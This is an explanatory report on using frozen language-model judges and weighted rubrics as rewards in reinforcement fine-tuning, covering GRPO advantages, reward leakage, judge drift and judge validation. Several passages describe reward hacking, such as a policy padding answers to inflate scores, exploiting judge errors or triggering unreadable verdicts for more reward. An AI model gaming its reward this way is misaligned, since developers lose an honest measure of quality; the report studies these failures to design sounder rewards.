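# Using a frozen language model as the judge in reinforcement fine-tuning: weighted rewards, leakage and drift

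## What a judge-based reward is

Reinforcement fine-tuning trains an existing language model further by scoring the answers it produces to a set of prompts. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, it doesn't give the model example answers to copy. Each answer receives a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make the kinds of answer that received high rewards more likely. A short program can compute the reward for arithmetic or code, but usually not for a medical explanation or a contract review, so developers have a second language model, the judge, score those answers against written criteria.

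The policy is the model being trained. Training makes it better at earning the judge's score, but whether it also gets better at the task depends on how well that score tracks quality. The score is what *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) calls a proxy reward. It stands in for a ground-truth reward that nobody can write down exactly, and the method assumes that raising the proxy reward also raises the ground-truth reward.

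### The training loop

A guide for developers, OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, works through a small example. A fictional company wants a model that answers questions about its security arrangements. For each question the policy must return a verdict (yes, no or needs review) and a short explanation. Training on the question "Do you have a dedicated security team?" goes as follows:

1. The policy samples several answers to the question. Each one is a rollout. Sampling involves chance, so the rollouts differ.
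2. A program compares each verdict with the correct one and gives 1 or 0. The judge, here GPT-4o, reads the explanation alongside the company's security document and a reference answer, and gives a score between 0 and 1. The reward is the average of the two numbers.
3. The training algorithm changes the policy's weights slightly, so that high-scoring rollouts become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.
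4. The loop moves on to the next question, and continues until the data run out or the developer stops it.

In this example, only the judge receives the security document and the reference answer. This material, called the judge's grounding, lets the judge detect invented details that sound plausible.

How strongly each rollout pulls on the weights depends on the algorithm. A common choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for a mathematics model. It is also the algorithm in AWS's *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (RFT) with Amazon Nova models*, a manual from Amazon's cloud division. GRPO compares the rollouts for one prompt with each other. If a group of $G$ rollouts earns the rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

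$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely in future, a negative one less likely.

Suppose four rollouts all give the correct verdict on the security team, and the judge scores their explanations 1.0, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5. The rewards are then 1.0, 0.875, 0.875 and 0.75, and the advantages are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Every rollout earned the program's half of the reward, so what the policy learns from this prompt depends only on the judge's scores.

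Only differences within the group count. A judge that marks every answer 0.1 too low does no harm, since subtracting the average removes the error, but a judge that overrates one rollout in four pushes the policy towards that rollout. Because the differences are then divided by the spread, rewards of 0.72, 0.71, 0.71 and 0.70 produce the same four advantages as the rewards above. So when the answers are nearly equal in quality, small errors by the judge can determine the update. If all the rollouts score the same, the group gives no signal. This fits providers' advice. OpenAI warns that reinforcement cannot improve a model that never succeeds at a task, and AWS recommends supervised fine-tuning first in that case.

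### Answers that no program can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on scores that a program can verify. It suits mathematics and code, though a simple program can still score answers wrongly in these fields. AWS gives the example of "1/3", "0.333" and "one-third", which a string comparison treats as three different answers.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a medical question that shows the larger difficulty: how much sodium bicarbonate should a 65 kg patient with dangerously acidic blood get in the first four hours? In the reference answer, a full correction would take 780 milliequivalents, but the recommended dose is only about 150 because correcting too fast is dangerous. A program could search an answer for "150", but it could not easily tell whether the answer explains why a partial correction is safer or mentions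 the risk of overcorrection. The rubric for this question, which is the list of weighted criteria that the judge applies, includes both points.

Contract review is similar, because no list of correct comments could cover everything a good reviewer might write. *Reinforcement fine-tuning with LLM-as-a-judge*, an AWS post reprinted by HKU SPACE, describes a policy that reads a contract and a set of guidelines and returns comments on risky clauses. The judge rates each comment from 1 to 5 on whether it quotes the contract and finds a real problem there, whether the guidelines support the concern, and whether the recommended action is clear.

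Providers differ on which tasks suit the method. OpenAI recommends tasks on which qualified experts, working independently, reach the same answer. AWS recommends it for tasks where quality is "subjective or multifaceted", such as creative writing. The two recommendations are partly compatible, because ten lawyers will write ten different comments on a clause but may still agree about which comments are good. If they can't agree on that, there is no standard for the judge to apply correctly.

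Judges are also useful when a program can check the final answer, because a right-or-wrong reward doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work that adds rubric criteria to penalise bad steps in solutions that reach the correct answer.

### From human preferences to rubrics

Using a model to supply the reward predates this method. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with ChatGPT, people compare pairs of answers and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices. Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book describes three steps: train a model to follow instructions, collect preferences and fit the reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model. The reward model has to learn what people want from many comparisons, and it tends to pick up surface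 features too. Gunjal and colleagues list answer length, formatting quirks and annotators' biases.

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, replaced some of the human raters with a language model that compared answers for harmlessness, guided by a short written list of principles. A reward model then learned from those comparisons. The term RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, comes from this paper. Researchers at Google later tried leaving out the reward model and having an off-the-shelf language model score answers directly during training. The modern arrangement is similar but adds a separate rubric for each prompt.

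In *Rubrics as Rewards*, a central paper on judge-based rewards, Gunjal and colleagues had language models use reference answers to write a rubric of 7 to 20 items for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, with GRPO, using 16 rollouts per prompt and gpt-4o-mini as the judge. In the most successful variant, the judge read the whole rubric and returned a single rating. Another variant used a weighted sum of separate verdicts on the rubric items.

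The main baseline was a policy trained with a judge that rated answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric. The rubric-trained policy scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a test of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Both gains are relative, so a 31% gain would raise a score of 20 to about 26.

A separate test on 1,000 held-out HealthBench prompts helps show how much of this gain comes from the rubrics. The policy trained with a judge that had no rubric scored 23.9%. The score was 31.7% when the judge compared each answer with a reference answer, 35.9% when it used rubrics derived from reference answers, and 32.0% when the rubric writer had no reference answer. A good part of the improvement over the plain judge therefore seems to come from the knowledge in the reference answers, and the rubric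 format adds a smaller amount. Some of the gain in the main comparison may also reflect the biases of gpt-4o-mini, which supplied both the training rewards and the HealthBench scores. Such biases are a less likely explanation for the GPQA-Diamond gain, since that score depends mostly on matching the chosen option, but that gain is also much smaller.

### Commercial services

Several companies run the loop for customers, who supply the prompts and the grading instructions. OpenAI's version is the best documented and is now closing. In OpenAI's *Graders*, "grader" means any scoring component, from a string comparison to a Python function. A model grader is what this report calls a judge. The customer names a model, writes its prompt with slots for the rollout and the reference answer, and sets a range for the score. Output that isn't a number counts as 0. A "multigrader" combines several scores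 with a formula, as in the security example.

OpenAI's *Deprecations* announced the end of the fine-tuning and evaluation platforms in May and June 2026, and by November OpenAI had added closing dates for most of the remaining judge models. The timetable is:

| Date | What OpenAI closes |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | New fine-tuning jobs, for organisations that had never run one |
| 2 July 2026 | New jobs, for organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days |
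| 23 October 2026 | o4-mini, plus the judge models o1, o3-mini and GPT-4.1 nano |
| 30 November 2026 | The evaluation platform and its graders |
| 11 December 2026 | The judge model o3 |
| 6 January 2027 | New fine-tuning jobs, for all remaining self-serve customers |
| 14 January 2027 | The judge models GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini |

OpenAI's service has probably stopped offering reinforcement fine-tuning already, because o4-mini was the only model it could train that way, though some customers can officially still start fine-tuning jobs until January. By mid-January, all nine models that could act as judges will be gone from the standard API. After that, a developer will be able to re-score an answer with the judge used to train the policy only if OpenAI agrees to provide dedicated capacity.

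Microsoft sells a closely related system with the same types of grader. Its *Reinforcement fine-tuning* lists o4-mini as generally available for training, GPT-5 as available for training by invitation, and GPT-4o and o3-mini as judges. In an April update, Microsoft (2026) added three GPT-4.1 models as possible judges. Judging is charged on top of training, and the service pauses a job when the combined cost reaches $5,000.

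Amazon offers reinforcement fine-tuning for Nova 2 Lite, one of its own models. AWS's *Setting up reward functions for Amazon Nova models* describes code-based checks for objective tasks and a "Model as Judge" option for subjective ones. To use a judge, the customer picks a hosted model and writes its instructions and scoring guidelines. In February 2026, AWS extended the service to two open-weight models, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (*Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models*).

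The contract-review project is Amazon's showcase. With the open-weight GPT OSS 120B as judge, the tuned Nova 2 Lite scored 4.33 out of 5, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, according to the post that HKU SPACE reprinted. Like the reward, this score comes from a language model. It also counts only the best comment each model made on a contract, which the post describes as an upper bound. The score therefore doesn't establish that a lawyer would prefer the tuned model's reviews.

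Smaller providers also sell the method. Fireworks AI's *Using Model-as-a-Judge for Reward in Reinforcement Fine Tuning* describes a Qwen2.5 32B model that, after training on a judge's scores, won 93.8% of creative-writing comparisons against the original model.

### Frozen judges, leakage and drift

A judge is frozen if its weights, prompt and settings stay the same while the policy trains. A judge can instead be updated during the run. Choosing a dated model version, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, keeps the weights fixed, but the developer is responsible for keeping the prompt and settings fixed too. If the grading instructions change mid-run, the judge is no longer frozen, even if the model is the same.

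Microsoft cautions that model graders are nondeterministic, so even a frozen judge can give the same answer two different scores. The judge's error rate can also change during training, as the policy changes and starts to write answers unlike those on which the developer tested the judge. If some of these answers exploit a mistake that the judge makes consistently, GRPO reinforces them. This is usually called reward hacking, which *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as raising the optimised reward while moving away from the quality it was meant to capture.

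"Reward leakage" has no settled definition in the literature. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a leaky set of tests is one that rewards wrong programs. In *Refunded but Rewarded* (2026), reward leakage is money that cashback schemes lose to abuse, which has nothing to do with training models. For judge-based rewards, two other meanings matter:

- **Leakage to the policy** happens when the policy gets access to the rubric, reference answer or grounding that only the judge should have. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports "reference leakage" in 60 training environments, most often through feedback text, tool results or error messages that contained part of the reference.
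- **Leakage into evaluation** happens when the judge, rubric or model family that shaped the policy also certifies it, so that the final score is no longer an independent test. The double role of gpt-4o-mini in *Rubrics as Rewards* is an example.

Judge drift is a change over time in the score a judge gives the same answer, caused by a new model version, prompt or setting. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, treat it as a measurement problem because the answers themselves have not changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) produces drift deliberately, either by substituting a smaller judge model or by telling the original model to choose the lower of two adjacent scores when in doubt.

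A judge that is frozen within each run can still drift between runs if the developer switches to a newer version. Under GRPO, a uniformly stricter judge would not change the advantages, so it would not affect training. But it would lower the average reward, and a developer comparing the two runs could mistake the stricter scoring for a worse policy.

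## Writing weighted criteria and computing the reward

To train against a judge, a developer writes the criteria, gives each one a weight, prompts the judge for verdicts that a program can read, combines the verdicts into one reward per rollout, and passes the rewards to GRPO. Each step affects what the policy learns, even if the judge makes no mistakes.

### Writing criteria and setting weights

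A criterion works best when it names something the judge can find in the answer. For example, "states the maximum daily dose" is easier to check than "is medically sound". *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2026) gives each criterion five parts: a weight, a description, the elements an answer must contain, the keywords to expect, and a method of checking.

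Small differences in a criterion's wording can decide whether an answer passes. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses a grading prompt that requires an answer to meet every part of a criterion, except that one example is enough when the criterion introduces a list with "such as" or "including". An answer that mentions only fever would therefore pass "names warning signs such as fever and confusion" but fail "names fever and confusion as warning signs".

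Developers set weights in several ways. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) either gives all criteria of one type, such as "hard" or "soft", the same fixed weight, or takes a separate weight for each criterion from the rubric. If experts have given some answers a total score, developers can infer the weights from those scores. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) used regression to infer how much each criterion had contributed to teaching assistants' marks on a set of university chemistry exams. Most of the inferred weights were close to whole numbers, and on three of the four questions the weights explained at least 98.5% of the variation in marks.

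Poorly chosen weights can reward the wrong behaviour. In OpenAI's *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), the policy had to name the most likely outcome of a medical case in a single phrase. The judge, GPT-4.1, added 0.15 for an exact match, 0.35 for a clinical synonym, 0.35 for the right disease family and 0.15 for overlapping words, and subtracted 0.10 for an unrelated answer. None of these five rules penalised saying too much, and the policy learned to pad its phrase with synonyms, doses and whole treatment plans. Some scores rose by 20 to 30 percentage points with no gain in clinical accuracy. OpenAI then rewrote the rubric to put 90% of the weight on clinical similarity and 10% on wording, and added worked examples for the judge.

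### Getting verdicts that a program can read

Developers usually have the judge answer in JSON, a text format with named fields. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the judge returns an explanation and then true or false for each criterion. The order can matter because a language model writes from start to finish, so an explanation can influence the verdict only if it comes first. In *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that judges were more accurate when they reasoned explicitly. The Los Alamos format puts the explanation last, but the order probably matters less there because the judge, GPT-OSS-20B, reasons before it writes its answer.

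When a criterion with a negative weight describes a flaw, such as "is overly verbose", the judge should return true if the answer has the flaw and false if it doesn't. A judge that confuses "met" with "good" would penalize concise answers instead of verbose ones, so the grading prompt in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* includes several examples of this kind.

It is safer to compute the weighted sum in a program than to have the judge do it. OpenAI's rewritten prompt has GPT-4.1 estimate the similarity of two strings and then compute a weighted sum, and the sum is wrong in one of the prompt's examples. For the reference "acute pancreatitis" and the answer "pancreatitis", the example shows a score of 0.843, but the prompt also deducts 0.05 when an answer leaves out "acute", so the score should be 0.793. If the judge returns only verdicts and a program computes the sum,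 the developer avoids such errors and can try different weights later without calling the judge again.

### From verdicts to advantages

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud and colleagues use a formula that allows for both desired and undesired properties. Let $w_k$ be the weight of criterion $k$, negative if the property is undesirable, and let $g_k$ be 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not. The reward is

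$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

The reward is the sum of the absolute weights of the desired criteria that the answer meets and the undesired criteria that it avoids, divided by the sum of the absolute weights of all criteria. It lies between 0 and 1, so rewards for prompts with long and short rubrics are on the same scale.

Suppose a medical rubric has four criteria: correct diagnosis (+5), dosage limit stated (+3), plain language (+2) and invented fact (−4). The absolute weights add up to 14. Four rollouts for one prompt might score as follows, with advantages from the GRPO formula in the previous section:

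| Rollout | Diagnosis (+5) | Dosage limit (+3) | Plain language (+2) | Invented fact (−4) | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | no | 14/14 | +1.40 |
| B | yes | no | yes | no | 11/14 | +0.41 |
| C | yes | yes | no | yes | 8/14 | −0.58 |
| D | no | no | yes | no | 6/14 | −1.24 |

GRPO will make A and B more likely and C and D less likely. Suppose the judge overlooks C's invented fact. C's reward rises to 12/14, and its advantage goes from negative to about +0.42. The other advantages change too, because each is measured against the group's average reward. B's falls from +0.41 to about +0.08, so training now reinforces C more strongly than B, which invents nothing but leaves out the dosage limit.

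A common alternative adds up the signed weights, divides by the total of the positive weights only, and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. Rao and Callison-Burch use this version, and so does *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026). The four rollouts then score 1.0, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. Their advantages stay the same because these rewards are the first set shifted and stretched.

The two formulas differ when clipping takes effect. Under the first, an answer that meets none of the desired criteria scores 4/14 if it invents nothing and 0 if it invents a fact. Under the second, the scores are 0 and −0.4, and clipping raises the −0.4 to 0, so the penalty for inventing a fact disappears. This affects the weakest answers, which are likely to be most common early in training.

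### Pass/fail or graded verdicts

Pass/fail verdicts on individual criteria can combine into a smooth total reward. The four criteria above can produce 13 different rewards, although each verdict has only two values. This approach satisfies two recommendations that seem to conflict. In the contract-review post that HKU SPACE reprinted, AWS recommends pass/fail verdicts because they vary less than scores from 1 to 10. OpenAI recommends "a smooth score, not a pass/fail stamp", so that the optimiser can detect small improvements.

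Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash judge 100 chatbot conversations and compared its verdicts with reference labels. The judge matched the label 87% of the time on factual accuracy, the only pass/fail criterion. On the four graded criteria, it matched the exact level only 38% to 58% of the time, though it was within one level 85% to 93% of the time. Exact matches are harder with several levels than with two, which explains part of the gap between the pass/fail and graded results. On a measure that corrects for chance and gives credit for near misses, the judge did better on one graded criterion, naturalness (0.72), than on factual accuracy (0.64), where near misses aren't possible. So the experiment doesn't show that pass/fail judging is more reliable in general.

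In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the judge gives no credit, half credit or full credit for criteria that a program can't check. Half credit suits a criterion that an answer can clearly half meet, for example by listing two of four warning signs. The alternative is to split such a criterion into several pass/fail ones.

AWS departs from its own advice in the contract-review project, where the judge averages each comment's 1-to-5 ratings on the three dimensions. The judge must give a comment 1 for grounding if it quotes the guidelines instead of the contract, but the comment would still average 3.7 with 5 on the other two. The judge also averages over all the comments on a contract, so a policy that submits only its best comment would lose no reward for the problems it leaves out.

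### One call per criterion or one for the whole rubric

The developer can send the judge the whole rubric at once and get back a list of verdicts, or send each criterion separately. Separate calls prevent the judge's assessment of one quality from affecting its verdict on another, a bias known in human raters as the halo effect, but they require more calls per answer. In the Los Alamos experiment, each training step had 64 prompts with 32 rollouts each, so one call per answer meant 2,048 calls. With 5 to 10 criteria per rubric, scoring each criterion separately would have taken about 10,000 to 20,000 calls per step.

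Pan and colleagues found that judges were more accurate when they assessed one criterion at a time. Their test set probably exaggerates the benefit, however, because it includes only criteria on which four judges had disagreed when assessing whole checklists at once.

On more ordinary material, the difference between grading criteria together and separately looks small. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, grading each medical criterion alone changed agreement with human experts by less than 1.5 percentage points. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested three inexpensive language models on nine sets of human-labelled answers and reached the same main conclusions with both methods. They also note that with separate calls, the cost rises much less than the number of requests. Still, for a training run with thousands of answers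 per step, a single call per answer seems a reasonable starting point, with separate calls for any criteria the judge grades unreliably.

A third option is to judge fewer criteria. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a small network that uses a criterion's text to predict how hard it is to meet and how well it separates good answers from bad ones. The method then selects the most informative criteria. A policy trained with half the usual number of criteria came within 0.1 points of one trained with all of them.

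### A weighted sum or one overall score

A weighted sum lets an answer make up for failing one criterion by meeting others. In the medical example, an answer with the wrong diagnosis can still score 9/14 by stating a dosage limit, using plain language and inventing nothing. An answer that gets the diagnosis right and invents nothing, but meets no other criterion, also scores 9/14, so GRPO treats the two as equally good.

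*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* includes a direct test of how much this matters. It describes policies that started from Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, and trained on the same medical prompts with different ways of combining the criteria. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which took no part in training, then scored the policies on two measures. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria for each question, much like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians wrote and that training never used, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Results are averages over three runs:

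| How the reward combined the criteria | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups, each group all-or-nothing | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score after reading the rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses, all-or-nothing | 36.8 | 35.0 |
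| Rewritten groups, four levels of credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| All criteria in one rewritten group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

The weighted sum did worst on appropriateness, and changing the weights didn't help. A single overall score did about as well as the rewritten groups of criteria. Each rewritten group has a "failure clause" naming something, such as delaying urgent care, that voids the whole group. This fits Gunjal and colleagues' finding that it worked best to have the judge read the rubric and then give a single rating. But every trained policy was less appropriate than the untrained model, whichever scoring method was used.

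*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also reports that, before any training, deleting the key recommendation from answers to 300 clinical cases lowered the weighted-sum reward by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. A policy can therefore increase its reward more by adding easy details than by getting the main decision right.

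The best choice depends on the task. In science, where criteria asked for real derivations, an overall score and simple grouping each recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, while the rewritten groups recovered 7.5. In writing, appropriateness rose by 16 points under the ordinary weighted sum. With an overall score, the developer also can't see which criteria the policy is failing. All-or-nothing groups are compound criteria, which judges often pass when an answer meets only part of them. A developer could reduce that risk by collecting a separate verdict on each criterion and having a program check that all of them pass.

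*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* keeps the separate verdicts but replaces the sum with a statistical model from educational testing. The model estimates an answer's quality from which criteria it meets, so two answers with the same total can get different rewards. The method raised the average criterion score by 1.7 points over ordinary GRPO on four datasets, a modest gain for a more complicated reward.

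### Why more criteria reduce noise but not shared bias

Bhattarai and colleagues give a statistical argument for using several criteria. Suppose that the judge's score on each criterion includes a random error with variance $\tau^2$, and that the errors are independent. In a weighted average some of them cancel, and the variance of the error in the reward is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{M_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_k |w_k|\right)^2}{\sum_k w_k^2}$$

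$M_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of criteria, which equals the actual number when all weights are equal. For the medical rubric it is 14² / (25 + 9 + 4 + 16) = 196/54, or about 3.6, so the four criteria reduce noise almost as well as four equally weighted ones would.

A developer who worries about wrong diagnoses could raise the weight of the diagnosis criterion from 5 to 20. An answer with the wrong diagnosis could then earn at most 9/29, or 0.31, instead of 0.64. But the effective number of criteria would fall to about 2, and the reward would depend mainly on the judge's verdict on the diagnosis. If the judge often gets that verdict wrong, the heavier weight makes the reward noisier.

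Errors that the criteria share do not cancel. If every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the variance becomes

$$\tau^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M_{\text{eff}}}\right)$$

If the judge's errors on different criteria are independent, the medical rubric removes about 72% of the noise variance. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it removes only 36%, and adding more criteria could never remove more than half. Errors can be correlated when, for instance, a judge biased towards long answers scores them too high on every criterion. GRPO subtracts this bias if it affects all the rollouts equally, but not if it favours the longest one.

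Adding more judges may not help much either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch compared language models with Jev, a commercial classifier that returns probabilities instead of text. In the cases where Jev was most confident but wrong, 96% of the language models' verdicts gave the same wrong answer. If the errors had been independent, about 50% would have. Some of these "errors" may be mistakes in the human labels, which would make all the judges look wrong together. Even so, the overlap is too large for a developer to assume that a second judge will catch the first one's errors.

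### Ties and unreadable verdicts

When all the rollouts for a prompt get the same reward, the group gives no training signal, though the developer has still paid for the answers and the judging. The GRPO formula would divide zero by zero, so Bhattarai and colleagues set the advantage to zero. Coarse rewards make ties common. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* merged all the criteria into one all-or-nothing group, all the rollouts tied in about two thirds of the rollout groups. These ties are a likely reason for the lower coverage in the last row of the table above.

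A developer can reduce ties by using finer criteria or partial credit, or by drawing new prompts until enough groups contain answers with different rewards. When a group's scores on a criterion are close together, the developer can also stretch them apart. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* uses this method but warns that if every answer fails an essential criterion, stretching alone could give the least bad one full credit.

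The developer also needs a rule for judge output that the program can't read. The Los Alamos system gives such a rollout a reward of 0. AWS, in the post that HKU SPACE reprinted, recommends a neutral 0.5 when an error occurs, so that it doesn't stop the training step. Suppose the judge's output for rollout A, the best of the four medical answers, is unreadable. The advantages would be:

| Rule for A | A | B | C | D |
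|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output readable | +1.40 | +0.41 | −0.58 | −1.24 |
| Reward of 0 | −1.55 | +1.18 | +0.43 | −0.06 |
| Reward of 0.5 | −0.53 | +1.60 | 0.00 | −1.07 |
| A left out of the group | none | +1.30 | −0.16 | −1.14 |

When the failure is an accident, a reward of 0 does the most damage, because it heavily penalises the best answer and makes C, with its invented fact, more likely. The neutral 0.5 does less harm here, but it creates a worse incentive if the policy can cause the failure, for example with very long answers or text that disrupts the JSON. Any answer that would have scored below 0.5 then earns more if the judge's verdict is unreadable. The untrained Los Alamos policy averaged 0.26, so an unreadable verdict would have earned it almost twice its usual reward. The zero rule instead gives the policy an incentive to write answers that the judge can process.

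The 0.5 is also neutral only if rewards run from 0 to 1. On the contract-review judge's 1-to-5 scale, it would be below the lowest possible score, so the developer would have to rescale the scores first.

NVIDIA's tutorial for NeMo Gym, a toolkit for building training environments, treats two kinds of judge failure differently. If the judge answers but its verdict is unreadable, the example gives a reward of 0.5. If the call itself fails, such as by timing out, the toolkit excludes the rollout from the results. A developer who prefers a zero rule could make the same distinction, giving 0 only for unreadable verdicts and retrying or dropping failed calls, which are rarely the policy's fault.

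A judge may also be unable to assess a criterion. Autorubric, the software by Rao and Callison-Burch, has a "cannot assess" verdict, with an option to skip the criterion. Skipping can inflate the score. If the judge skipped the dosage limit for rollout B, B would score 11 out of 11 and tie with A. A policy could then earn more reward by being vague about dosage than by leaving it out.

### The Los Alamos experiment

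Bhattarai and colleagues combined most of these pieces in one training run, reported in May 2026. They started with about 100,000 scientific and technical documents from the US Office of Scientific and Technical Information. GPT-OSS-120B, a large open-weight model, analysed each document and then wrote questions, each with a source passage, a weighted rubric, expected terms and checking instructions. A program discarded examples with missing fields or too few criteria. This left roughly 100,000 questions with 5 to 10 criteria each. The questions were split into 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing.

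The policy was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the judge was a frozen GPT-OSS-20B. Using a smaller model as the judge kept costs down, since the rubrics are written only once but judging happens at every step. The judge saw the question, the answer, the rubric and up to 50,000 characters of the source passage, while the policy saw only the question. For each criterion the judge could award anything from zero to the full weight, and the reward was the total awarded divided by the sum of the weights, none of which were negative. The judge ran at a temperature of 0.1, which keeps its output nearly the same from call to call.

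The optimiser was a slight variant of GRPO that compares each rollout's reward with the average of the other 31, instead of the average of the whole group. With 32 rollouts, this makes the advantages only about 3% larger. A small penalty also discouraged the policy from moving far from the original model.

On the held-out test questions, the original model earned 26.1% of the available reward. A version trained with supervised fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs from the same documents earned 41.8%, and the GRPO policy earned 71.7%. All three scores came from the judge used in training. They show that the policy learned to score higher with this judge on new questions, but not how much of the gain would remain if another judge or a human expert scored the answers.

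Four outside benchmarks, which the judge did not score, provide a more independent test:

| Benchmark | Original model | After GRPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.53% | 85.44% | +0.91 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 50.06% | 52.88% | +2.82 |
| GPQA Main (graduate-level science) | 25.22% | 33.93% | +8.71 |
| GPQA Diamond (a harder selection) | 24.24% | 32.32% | +8.08 |

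Bhattarai and colleagues interpret the larger gains on GPQA as a sign that training on scientific rubrics improves scientific reasoning. That is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than four improvements suggest. GPQA Diamond is a subset of GPQA Main, so the two results overlap, and the gain on Diamond amounts to 16 more correct answers out of 198. GPQA questions have four options, and the original model scored no better than guessing, so some of the gain could come from handling the question format better. The supervised version was not run on the outside tests, so it is also unclear whether the gains come from this kind of training or simply from more practice with scientific text.

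Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that they did only one training run, with one policy size and one family of judges, and that they did not measure how often the judge agrees with human experts. They also did not train a comparison policy on a single overall score. The experiment is therefore evidence that the complete recipe works better than no training on these documents, but it does not show how much the weighted criteria contributed.

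## Choosing a judge model and testing it before training

The Los Alamos team trained against GPT-OSS-20B without measuring how often experts would agree with its verdicts. A developer can measure this before training by sampling answers from the untrained policy, having experts mark each criterion as met or not met, and comparing their marks with the judge's. The answers should come from the policy because a judge that grades polished answers well may still misgrade the partial, muddled answers of a small model.

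The sample doesn't have to be large. If a judge wrongly passes 5% of failed criteria, about 400 failed criteria are enough to estimate that rate to within roughly two percentage points. Sixty answers with ten criteria each would supply them if 70% of the criteria fail. The true margin is somewhat wider because a judge's errors on the same answer tend to be correlated. When each prompt has its own rubric, a criterion may occur only once, so the developer has to group similar criteria, such as dosage limits or warnings, to see which kinds the judge gets wrong.

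Public rankings of judges are a poor substitute for this test. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges on three benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench, which records human preferences between chat answers, and twentieth on JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can pick the objectively correct answer.

### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the share of verdicts on which judge and expert coincide. It can look good for bad reasons. If experts find that 30% of criteria are met, a program that always returns "not met" agrees with them 70% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

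$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement, and $p_e$ is how much agreement luck alone would produce, given how often the judge and the experts each mark a criterion "met". The program that marks every criterion "not met" gets a kappa of 0. A judge that marks 30% of criteria "met" and agrees with the experts on 85% of all criteria gets 0.64.

Norman and colleagues found that raw agreement on MT-Bench was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa for every judge. Kappa's correction for chance agreement probably doesn't explain the whole gap. With two equally common labels, 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.70, but judges with that much raw agreement had a kappa of only about 0.5. The raw figures exclude comparisons that humans called a tie, while the kappa figures apparently include them. A developer should compute raw agreement and kappa on the same verdicts.

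### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is a criterion that the judge passes and the reference rejects. A false negative is the reverse. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports both for seven candidate judges. Each candidate graded answers by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the future policy, to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. The reference was the majority vote of a panel of three frontier models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. All figures are percentages of all verdicts:

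| Judge | Agreement, medical | Agreement, science | False positives, medical | False positives, science | False negatives, medical | False negatives, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 92.1 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.0 | 90.4 | 7.7 | 8.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4 | 90.8 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
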